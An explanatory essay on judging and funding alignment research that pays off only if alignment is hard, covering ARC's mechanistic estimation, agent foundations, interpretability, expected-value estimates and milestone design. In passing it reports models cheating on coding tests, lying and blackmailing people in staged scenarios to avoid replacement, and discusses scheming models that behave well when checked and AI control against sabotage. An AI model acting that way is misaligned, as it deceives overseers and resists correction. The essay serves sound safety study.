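# How to judge alignment research that pays off only if alignment is hard

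## What it means for research to pay off only if alignment is hard

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers worry that a system could pick up different goals during training and, once capable enough, act on them against people's interests. One of the main current methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

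Nobody knows how capable AI systems can become before such methods stop working. When a system is much better at science than any scientist, human raters cannot reliably tell its sound answers from its persuasive ones, so their ratings reward persuasion. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy argued similarly that most current techniques depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart its overseers and too short-sighted to pursue objectives far removed from its training. It expected monitoring to weaken too, since a capable system might learn to tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. It also conceded that this kind of misalignment is speculative.

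Many people who train models at AI companies expect something different. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, summarised their view in 2025: language models do not seem very dangerous, progress is generally smooth, the worrying abilities are harder to acquire than good behaviour, and a model is unlikely to succeed at deception on its first attempt.

In a hard world, existing alignment and oversight methods break down before AI becomes superhuman, or when it does. In an easy world, existing methods are enough if people keep applying them carefully. An agenda is a line of research with a stated end goal and an account of how reaching it would reduce risk. Some agendas are worth much more in one world than in the other. An agenda has a conditional payoff if it is useful only under some condition, which here is that alignment is hard. In an easy world, even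 complete success on such an agenda would duplicate what existing methods had already done with less effort.

Other safety research offers a deployable safety gain, meaning a measurable improvement in the safety of an AI system now in use. For example, the makers of a filter that catches jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) can count the successful attacks before and after they install it.

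### How much research is for the harder cases

Arb Research's reviewers used a scheme from the researcher Richard Ngo to guess each agenda's "target case", the range of alignment difficulty in which the work would help. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, its goals stay short-term and deception is hard. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive people without any practice, hide messages in ordinary text and interfere with their own training. The pessimistic case lies between these. The reviewers labeled most mainstream work "average".

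The review covers 74 agendas, not counting its entries for whole companies, and 62 of them have a label. Twenty-five are labelled average, 19 pessimistic and 18 worst-case, so 37 are for something harder than the average case. These include all nine theory agendas. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment, the ordinary work of correcting a model's outputs, but only one to ten on the agenda that includes ARC's work, described below.

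The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and called these labels their best guess. Work labelled worst-case can still be useful today. The reviewers gave that label to AI control, a set of protocols for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it, but a company can run such protocols on the models it already has. The 37 harder-case agendas are therefore an upper bound, and probably a loose one, on the number that pay off only if alignment is hard. The agendas that are difficult for a funder to judge are those that target a world where alignment is hard and yield no deployable safety gain along the way.

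### Three agendas

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. The usual way to learn what a network does is to run it on sample inputs, but sampling is bad at finding rare events. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC's researchers want to deduce such behaviour from the network's structure and its weights, the numbers set during training. Predictions made this way are called mechanistic estimates. Arb Research described the current goal as estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Such estimates would tell people something about a network without changing its behaviour. The benefit would come later, if developers encounter a model whose worst behaviour ordinary tests cannot find.

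The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, became known in alignment for agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making that it meant as groundwork for aligned AI. A typical problem is to find the conditions under which an agent that can rewrite itself can be sure that the new version will keep its goals. Arb Research described how researchers hoped this work would lead to safety. They would first understand agents in a way that does not depend on what the agents are made of, then find out what is impossible and what any aligned system must have, and eventually design systems that remain safe while they reflect on and modify themselves. Today's language models are not idealised agents of this kind, and engineers cannot use theorems about such agents to decide what to change in the models.

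Ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks completely, is a much bigger field, with 100 to 200 people by the reviewers' estimate. Researchers break a trained network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and intervene on the components to test the descriptions. A full circuit diagram would let them predict what a model would do in untested situations or change its goals directly. A partial diagram has some uses, but it cannot show that a model hides nothing, because the hidden part may lie in whatever remains unexplained. Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability methods beat methods that ignore a model's internals. Some interpretability researchers have responded by applying light tools to concrete safety problems now, an approach known as pragmatic interpretability. Funders can judge that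 work by the deployable gains it has produced.

### Why the usual signs are missing

Safety engineers normally learn that a technique works when a benchmark score rises, a lab adopts the technique, or incidents become rarer. The three agendas above can make excellent progress without any of this happening.

Benchmarks test existing models, and existing methods already achieve much of what the benchmarks measure on those models. Research for a hard world would add whatever is still needed after those methods fail, which such benchmarks mostly don't measure. Companies also don't adopt this research, because a company about to release a model wants something that improves that model, and a theorem or a half-finished circuit diagram does not. Resolution, a large alignment nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, said at its launch that no existing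 nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models.

Incident counts are the least informative of these. They include only failures that somebody noticed, but a hard world is defined by failures that overseers miss. Several years with few reported incidents would fit an easy world and a hard world in which systems had learned when to behave well equally. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, argue more generally that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important classes of failure are absent.

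So the absence of these signs is not evidence against an agenda, but it isn't evidence for one either, because a worthless agenda would also lack them. The signs may be absent for a long time. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that fundamental research in any field often takes many years or even decades to yield usable techniques.

In practice, research seldom meets this condition perfectly. Resolution's founders name agent foundations and heuristic arguments (ARC's line of work) as agendas with long-horizon goals, but expect some of the deeper ideas in these agendas to have more modest uses in existing language models. They may well be right, but a researcher who claims such a use has to defend it by the ordinary standard, because a funder can test whether an idea helps a model that exists.

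### What a funder can still check

If we can't judge research by its outcomes, we have to judge the research itself, and some research is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorted research into three kinds. He was asking how people could evaluate alignment research done by AIs, but a funder faces the same difficulty with research done by humans.

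In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a precise quantitative metric improved. Much of the work that makes AI systems more capable is like this. In normal science, evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, and whether an experimental result is interesting. Carlsmith includes mathematics and logic in this category because people have strong, well-established ways of checking proofs. Conceptual research can't be checked with experiments or formal methods, so evaluators must rely on thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, fields in which he considers humanity's record of reaching consensus and making clear progress much weaker. He regards a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, but he is concerned about the part that is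 conceptual.

One reply to Carlsmith was that the three kinds are a distraction and that the only thing that matters is how easy progress is to verify. On this account, a few people in the sciences with good judgement see the answer early from hints, then collect ever more direct evidence until the others have to accept it and give up bad theories. Where no such evidence is available, bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them gain seniority and hire others who agree.

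The single scale is the better tool for a funder, though Carlsmith's categories help explain why a piece of work sits where it does on it. They also show, as the scale does not, that one agenda can be of several kinds at once. Mathematicians can check a theorem from MIRI line by line. Anyone with the computing power can compare one of ARC's estimates with the result of sampling, which is close to watching a number go up. Experiments can refute the predictions of an interpretability researcher's account of a circuit. But even a flawless proof can be irrelevant to alignment. In each case, the claim that the result would help align a superhuman system is hard to check, and getting from the result to that claim is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

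### Who pays for it

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the leading philanthropic funder, offered roughly $40 million over five months in a 2025 call covering 21 research areas. The call aimed to find safety techniques for AI agents near human level and, separately, techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. The foundation was far from confident that any existing technique would scale to superintelligence, and it did not think engineering alone would be enough to get there.

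The foundation still set a high bar for three areas. One was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new agendas in case none of the current approaches is sufficient. Applicants in that area had to explain how their plan would deal with scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals while pretending to comply. The other two were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new, more transparent model designs. But the foundation starred the estimation of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is very close to what ARC does. A star meant that it was especially eager to fund an area. Plausibly, the foundation had no objection to hard-world research as such, but was wary of research it would have to judge by argument alone. The model designs fit that reading less well, since they can be tested.

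Funding has grown very quickly since. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover all kinds of safety work, so they don't show how much goes to research that pays off only if alignment is hard. Two grants give a better idea of that. Coefficient Giving committed $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, although the largest grants expected under the 2025 call were about $5 million.

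Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would use the money to move towards higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. The second aim matters for research that pays off only if alignment is hard, because finding a convincing obstacle would help show whether it is. The grant has a $108 million base, and Resolution says the other $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power, neither of which is a research result.

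Governments also fund some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a total of £27 million for the first 60 projects, which range from learning theory to economics and were chosen from more than 800 applications. The stated motive is a mild version of the hard-world premise, that methods which work on today's models may not work on future ones. AI companies contributed too. OpenAI described its $7.5 million, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, as support for independent and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. UK AISI first said that a second round would open in summer 2026. Its page for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely,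 though the institute expects to make other academic grants.

More money for AI safety may come from people who own shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) linked the next wave of safety philanthropy to two stock-market listings, and by late November Anthropic had gone public. Chen (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026) suspects that several established funders also have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted suggested this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less then.

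That is doubtful for research that pays off only if alignment is hard. A crash would probably come with slower progress in AI, which would give foundational work the years it needs. Money is most plentiful when AI is advancing fast, which is also when a theory that takes a decade to mature is least likely to arrive in time.

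## How a conditional payoff enters a funder's estimate

A funder can't wait to see whether research for a hard world pays off, so the decision to pay for it rests on an expected value. The funder estimates the chance of each thing that has to go right, multiplies those chances together, and multiplies the result by the benefit if they all do. For an agenda that pays off only in a hard world, the estimate has four factors:

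value = chance that the world is hard × chance that the agenda reaches its technical goal × chance that the result is ready and used in time × risk removed if it is

The technical goal is what the researchers are trying to achieve, such as ARC's aim of deducing a large network's behaviour from its weights. "Ready and used in time" means that developers have a usable result and apply it before they build the systems that need it. The risk is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control and people cannot get it back. The last factor is how many percentage points the result would take off the chance of takeover if alignment is hard.

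Strictly, each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier conditions being met. The second, for example, is the probability of reaching the goal given that alignment is hard. The product of these probabilities is then exact, even if the factors are not independent. People seldom estimate them this way, though.

### Whether the world is hard

Paul Christiano estimated the first factor in *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return to lead the organisation. He guessed a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

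Most published estimates from 2025 and 2026 are of a different quantity. Two of those below come from *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, and two come from *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

| Whose estimate | What it is an estimate of | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
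| Greenblatt | Takeover by misaligned AI | 35% |
| Greenblatt | Any catastrophe during AI development, including takeover and human power grabs | 50% |
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Human extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |

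Only the first row can go directly into the formula. Takeover can happen in an easy world if developers apply good methods badly, and a hard world can end well if someone finds a new method or governments agree not to build the dangerous systems. Christiano's estimate of takeover is similar to his 20–30%, but he called the match a bit coincidental for roughly these reasons.

The behaviour of frontier models is the most direct evidence on this factor. In early 2025, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was nervous because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying, and blackmailing people in staged scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, as measured by a test in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving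 and a third judges the transcript. Simple additions to the training data cut one class of failure, which included the blackmail, to essentially zero. Some people drew strong conclusions from this sort of progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Leike thinks alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. In early 2024, his colleague Evan Hubinger listed three ways training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He gave 5–10% to pretraining (learning to predict text) alone, 10–15% to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character among those the model can imitate, and 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, which reward a system for gathering resources and power. In *Alignment remains a hard,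 unsolved problem* (2025), he lowered the first estimate to 1–5% because years of scaling had produced predictors and no agents with goals of their own. He still found the third the most worrying, and developers had done too little training of that kind to learn much about it.

Good behaviour in today's models, such as a low count of incidents, should only slightly change a funder's estimate of the probability that alignment is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such behaviour had a 95% chance of appearing if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability that alignment is hard from 25% to 22%. An observation six times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy would raise the same 25% to 67%. An example might be a model that passes every behavioural test while researchers find a plan to deceive in its internals.

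The failures of 2026 are harder to interpret. In the discussion under his post, Christiano argued that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now. A critic replied that companies' models had hacked outside firms unnoticed for weeks, and doubted that any technique now in production could scale further. If Christiano is right, the hacks are mostly evidence of carelessness, and a funder can learn little from them about whether careful work would be enough.

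### Whether the agenda can reach its goal

The research can be tested even though the first factor makes its payoff conditional. ARC's researchers can use existing networks to investigate whether they can predict a network's behaviour from its weights with less computation than sampling takes. The answer doesn't depend on whether alignment is hard, though it would be worth little if alignment were easy. A funder who hears that an agenda "only matters if alignment is hard" has therefore learned about the first factor but not the second.

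Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He described two bets behind the plan. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so the kind of automated search that trains a network could also explain it. An older ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, had already identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because no simple argument suggested that it should work.

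David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, is much more pessimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reported that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave them "~0%". His biggest worry was about brute facts. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why. Once researchers accept some facts without explanation, they need a rule that stops them from accepting "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" in the same way, and Matolcsi did not think ARC had one.

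Christiano replied in 2026, in the discussion under Matolcsi's post, that ARC no longer makes such exceptions for purely computational systems. In chess, for example, researchers should be able to deduce how much a program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than they could by playing out many games. ARC now takes facts on trust only when the inputs come from a source that nobody can specify, such as human writing. He called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable. That is good for a funder, because ARC could no longer excuse a failure on a purely computational system by calling the behaviour a brute fact. But it isn't a reason to raise the 10%, because a bolder claim is also more likely to be false, and ARC cannot yet make such deductions for even the simplest networks.

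Time at ARC has made some people more favorable to its agenda and others less. Matolcsi left because he had lost faith in the agenda, while in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* a vocal critic partly retracts earlier criticism after a work trial there of about three months.

Tests on existing networks cover only part of the goal, since none of those networks is a superhuman schemer. Researchers can narrow the gap with model organisms, which are models they deliberately misalign in order to study. Because they know what is wrong with such a model, they can check whether a method finds the fault, even in a world where ordinary models never develop it. Less of agent foundations can be tested. Its proofs are valid whether alignment is easy or hard, but no machine exists on which to try out the design they are supposed to lead to.

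### Whether anyone uses the result, and what it would prevent

The third factor depends on AI timelines and on what the laboratories do. Christiano expects that even very good work on delaying the danger would gain months or years, and probably not decades. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a 2026 plan for a responsible company in the lead, assumes that rivals are 1 to 12 months behind. The planners expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

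A method can also be ready in time but not fit the way companies work. ARC hopes to build its explanation of a model alongside the model's training, from the start. Matolcsi thought that if a company was only refining a model it had trained years earlier, this could be fatal to the plan, or ARC might have to ask the company to start again. The roadmap also warns that competitors who are racing hard will not adopt an expensive alignment solution even if the leader gives it to them. However, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee in 2026, so he would at least have a hearing at one large developer.

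Progress in automated research could push this factor up or down. Leike expects AI systems to become as good as people at alignment research through a series of small improvements. They might then finish ARC's programme in time, but they might also do so without any grant today, and a funder should count only the difference the money makes. Christiano argues for starting now because AI systems may still be bad at conceptual research when it is needed, and people in a crisis will struggle to check unfamiliar ideas quickly enough to trust them.

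The last factor, the risk removed, has the least evidence behind it. Ordinary training scores a model on its behaviour, so a model that behaves well to avoid correction scores as highly as one that is sincere. Christiano hopes to score a model partly on what its internal mechanism would lead it to do in situations that nobody can stage. He is convinced that this would be transformative, but said that ARC's account of how to refer to things in the world, as opposed to how they look to an observer, is far from complete. Another commenter doubted that the network contains the needed information, and no experiment on a small network can settle that doubt. In this commenter's view, alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and their circumstances, so even a complete account of the weights would leave out the people and their circumstances.

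### A worked example

Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 2% of the risk, or 0.4 percentage points, and it includes some smaller routes to impact besides the main plan. He didn't publish the calculation behind this estimate. If all of the 0.4 points came from the 10% chance of success, success would have to lower the risk by 4 points on average. If success helped only in worlds where alignment is hard, and a quarter of worlds are like that, it would have to lower the risk by 16 points in each of them.

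The following numbers are illustrative and are not Christiano's, though the first two are close to his. Take a 25% chance that the world is hard, a 10% chance that the agenda reaches its goal, a 50% chance that developers use the result in time, and a 30-point cut in takeover risk if they do:

0.25 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.00375

The estimate comes to about 0.4 percentage points, or a one in 267 chance of preventing a takeover. The 10% already includes the chance of finishing before superhuman AI arrives, so the 50% should cover only what remains, mainly whether developers adopt the method. Otherwise the estimate counts the risk of running out of time twice. The near match with Christiano's total doesn't independently support the estimate, because 0.5 × 0.30 is 15 points, almost the same as the 16 that his figures imply.

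If a funder gives a hard world a 25% chance and the agenda a 10% chance of reaching its goal, and expects developers to use the result half the time and the result to remove 30 percentage points of risk when used, the expected reduction in risk is about 0.38 points. Someone impressed by recent models who puts the chance of a hard world at 12.5% gets 0.19 points, as does someone who halves any other factor. A twofold disagreement therefore changes the estimate equally wherever it occurs, but the factors differ in how much people disagree about them and how easily they can find out who is right. Estimates of ARC's chances of reaching its goal run from nearly zero to 20%, and researchers can investigate that question today. The chance of a hard world may stay disputed until the systems in question exist.

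### Where the estimate is weak

The agenda's chance of success probably depends on whether alignment is hard. Christiano thinks that the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem. If so, the hard worlds are disproportionately those where networks are hard to explain, which is where ARC's methods are least likely to work. If the agenda has a 12% chance of success in easy worlds and 4% in hard ones, its overall chance is still 10%, but its value in the example drops from 0.4 points to 0.15.

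The chance that developers use the result is also linked to how much risk it could remove. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated a takeover risk of 7% if governments cooperate closely and allow about ten years for safety work, and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. Careful developers would be the most likely to use ARC's result, but would have the least risk left for it to remove. Suppose developers are careful in half of hard worlds, with a 90% chance of using the result and 10 points of risk to remove, and careless in the other half, with a 10% chance of using it and 50 points to remove. The averages are 50% and 30 points, as in the example. Multiplying those averages gives a risk reduction of 15 points, but calculating each half separately and then averaging gives 7, so the agenda is worth less than half as much.

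Christiano raised another objection himself, and called it one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In the example, a result can't remove 30 points of risk from hard worlds unless the risk there is at least 30%, which accounts for 7.5 of Christiano's 20 points. The other 12.5 could all lie in easy worlds, where a project that removed 3% of the risk would be worth as much as the whole agenda. Christiano agrees that most alignment work should go into understanding and improving current methods, and claims only that a little should go into new ones, which he thinks the field undervalues. A funder therefore has to compare the next grant to ARC with the next grant for better use of existing methods, and the formula can't do that without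 a second estimate.

One person often supplies every number, so the errors may all lean the same way. Suppose four people each estimate one factor, and each is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. Their errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If one enthusiast makes all four estimates and doubles each, the product is 16 times too high. People who work on an agenda are also selected for optimism about it. Matolcsi remarked that ARC's staff would do something else with their careers if they were as pessimistic as he is. Outsiders tend to fall into camps too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a study by Field which found that AI experts divide into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. A person's camp may well affect their estimate of every factor.

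*The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk from AI into four probabilities, whose product can vary widely. In its illustrative scenarios, inputs of 0.8 and above give a total risk of around 70%, while one input of 0.5 and three of 0.01 give about 0.01%. When the paper came out, its authors knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

Very small factors are also hard to use when they are given only as "~0%". Matolcsi admitted that "~0%" might sound overconfident, and explained that with the stakes so high, any larger number given out of caution would oblige him to go back to ARC. He was trying to avoid Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit dictates what a person does. That is a reasonable way to choose a job, but a funder needs to know whether "~0%" means a 1% chance of technical success or a 0.01% chance. The example is worth 0.04 points at 1%, and a hundredth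 of that at 0.01%.

The four-factor product can also underestimate an agenda's value, because it leaves out alternative routes to a payoff. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises a Google plan that depended on eight conditions all holding. If each had a 90% chance, the plan would have a 43% chance. The essay recommends plans with several alternative routes, so that one failure doesn't make the whole plan fail. Matolcsi was pessimistic about ARC's main plan but saw a decent chance that the work would produce a useful empirical technique. A funder should estimate that benefit separately and add it to the product.

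## Intermediate milestones: turning a distant goal into checkable steps

The chance that an agenda reaches its technical goal is the one factor in a funder's estimate that researchers can investigate today. Waiting to see whether it does could take a decade. A funder therefore needs milestones, which are intermediate results that researchers state in advance and others can check. Many agendas have results labelled as milestones, but few of these would change a sceptic's mind.

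### How to build one

It is better to plan backwards from the end goal than forwards from existing methods. This means writing down everything that has to be true for the work to reach the goal, picking the assumption most likely to be false, and looking for a result that researchers could probably get within a year or two if the assumption is true but would struggle to get if it is false. Researchers tend to plan forwards instead, asking what they could do next with the methods they already have and promising to do it. They usually deliver, because they chose the result for being within reach.

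A funder learns more from a milestone when the team's chance of hitting it depends more on whether the agenda will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of reaching its goal. The team would hit a demanding milestone 80% of the time if the agenda is going to work and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hitting the milestone raises the funder's estimate to 31%, and missing it lowers the estimate to under 3%. For an easier milestone, the chances might be 95% and 85%. Hitting that one raises the estimate from 10% to 11%, and five such successes in a row, if they are independent, raise it to only 16%.

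A milestone also needs a threshold that the team could fail to reach, which "progress on understanding networks" lacks. The team has to commit to what will count as success, and usually to a date. Otherwise it could describe any outcome as a partial success, and its announcement would not be evidence of progress. Someone outside the group also has to be able to check the result, because the group's next grant may depend on it.

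### ARC before it had a benchmark

ARC wants to deduce how a network behaves from its weights, but for years its researchers could not say when a deduction was good enough. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the sequel to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, covers how ARC tried to make "explained" more concrete. ARC chose two tasks that a good explanation ought to make possible. Low probability estimation is estimating the chance of an event too rare to turn up in samples. Mechanistic anomaly detection is noticing when a model produces a good-looking result for a different reason than usual.

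*Low probability estimation* (Jacob Hilton, 2025) describes how ARC tested the first task on small language models with one to four layers. The researchers picked words that a model would rank as its top prediction on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and used several methods to estimate that probability. Each method had enough computing power for about 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers used a billion runs to find the true answer. ARC's best method, which used the model's internals, beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

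The setup was close to ideal for a milestone because it had a known answer and strong competing methods, which outperformed ARC's. But Hilton pointed out that ARC's method looked only at the last layer, so the result is weak evidence against methods that use the whole network. ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. That is sensible research, but a funder who counts only the later successes on easier problems will overrate the agenda.

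The matching sampling principle gave the Alignment Research Center a benchmark for judging its progress. Eric Neyman wrote in the center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the organization had previously had "no particular benchmark" for this.

### The matching sampling principle

Neyman starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, search for situations that set it off, and train the model until they can't find any more. The plan has two large gaps. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and even with a perfect detector, developers who rely on samples will not notice a catastrophe that happens once in a trillion runs. The principle is about the second gap, and ARC has a separate plan for the first.

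The principle is the conjecture that people can deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as they can estimate it by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. The deduction may use a short explanation of how the network works. No human has to understand this explanation, which could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable.

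In symbols, let M be a network with weights θ, and x a random input. Someone who runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs makes an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle asserts that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, such that for every ε:

running time of G ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run M once

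(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M

With ε = 0.01, for example, G may use about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be no more than 1% of the output's standard deviation. G must also be mechanistic, a requirement ARC can't yet define.

Neyman noticed that a useless method could satisfy this version, because the explanation could contain the answer and G could copy it out. So ARC gave the network a second input, a context c, and required G to be accurate on average over random contexts. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for all of them, so it has to describe how the network works. Funders could test any milestone the same way, by asking how a team that had understood nothing might still reach it.

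Deduction could estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe with far fewer runs than sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million, and suppose its structure shows that the three are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and a researcher would need roughly 10¹⁸ random runs to see it once. A researcher who knows the structure can estimate the chance of each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. The estimate would be rough, since each condition would turn up only about once in its million runs, but sampling the catastrophe directly would take far too many runs to give any useful estimate.

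Sampling is hard to beat because it works whether or not anyone understands the network. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and, on a naive analysis, should output 1 on half of its inputs, but actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples reveal the difference, whereas a deductive method has to find the reason for it. Several gates might reuse the same inputs, or only the first ten bits might matter, which leaves 1,024 cases to check, 49% of which give 1. If some circuits had such a bias with no short explanation, sampling would outperform deductive methods on them and the principle would be false.

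ARC asks only to match sampling because some behaviour is random in a way that leaves no shortcut for predicting it. If the estimator has time to check only 512 of those 1,024 cases, it will do just slightly better than sampling. Neyman expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but matching sampling on random networks does not test that expectation.

The principle as stated is also only that an explanation exists, which is of little use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which another algorithm tracks the training and builds up the explanation as the training algorithm builds up the network, at no more than about the same cost. A company would pay roughly double for training. The two versions correspond to ARC's two bets, that explanations exist and that people can find them cheaply. Christiano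 gives the second bet less than even odds, so a funder would learn the most from a milestone for "train and explain".

### Who decides what counts as mechanistic

ARC illustrates the missing definition with an example. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, and G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is 1. In Neyman's account, G should estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is almost zero, because nothing in its explanation connects those inputs to the rest. If the network does output 1 on every input, a short explanation should exist, and G needs that explanation before it can estimate 1.

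Mike Winer states the rule more directly in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from June 2026. An estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour is like observed behaviour, either for the whole model or for any part of it, because a deceptive model would behave well on whatever inputs people check.

An outsider can time an estimator and measure its error, but has to argue with ARC about whether it is mechanistic. This matters little for random networks, because a fast and accurate method is hard to get by cheating, but it matters much more for trained ones. With enough computing power, someone could fit a predictor to thousands of similar trained networks and beat sampling without deducing anything. When ARC opened a public contest on random networks in 2026, it gave this as a reason why a contest on trained networks would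 be harder to build.

### The ladder

ARC has tried to establish the principle in particular cases. These run roughly from easier to harder, though the recurrent case is not clearly easier than the last one.

| Rung | What the estimator has to predict | Does it need an explanation? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces | Chance that a random point lies on the right side of many random planes | No | Reached in 2025 |
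| Random networks | Average output of a network before any training | No | Reached by May 2026 for wide networks of fixed depth |
| One trained layer | Average output of a very wide two-layer network after training of its second layer | Yes | Partial progress |
| Random recurrent networks | Average output of a network that reuses the same weights at every step | Unclear, since structure can arise by chance | Open |
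| Fully trained networks | Accuracy, or the chance of a rare failure, after ordinary training | Yes | Open, even for a model with 432 parameters |

For the half-spaces, ARC's algorithm processes the planes one at a time, keeping a simple polynomial that approximates the region left so far. The same approach can estimate how often a random logical formula is true. For random networks, the algorithm starts from the known statistics of the inputs and computes each layer's averages, variances and higher-order correlations from those of the layer before. Neyman had a test and a proof sketch in 2025, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gave the full result.

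In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center compared their goal to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. They called their result part of the "base case". The "inductive step" would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which they expected to be much harder.

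The third rung is the first that requires an explanation, in this case a set of tables describing the function the network has learned. ARC found how to supply the tables when the hidden layer is wide enough, and believed it could build them up during training. Turning them into an estimate means adding up an infinite series, which ARC could do efficiently only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. Neyman reported substantial progress, but in June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying and using structure. He added that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

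Nothing that ARC has published since changes the table. The Alignment Research Center's blog listed no newer post on 12 November 2026.

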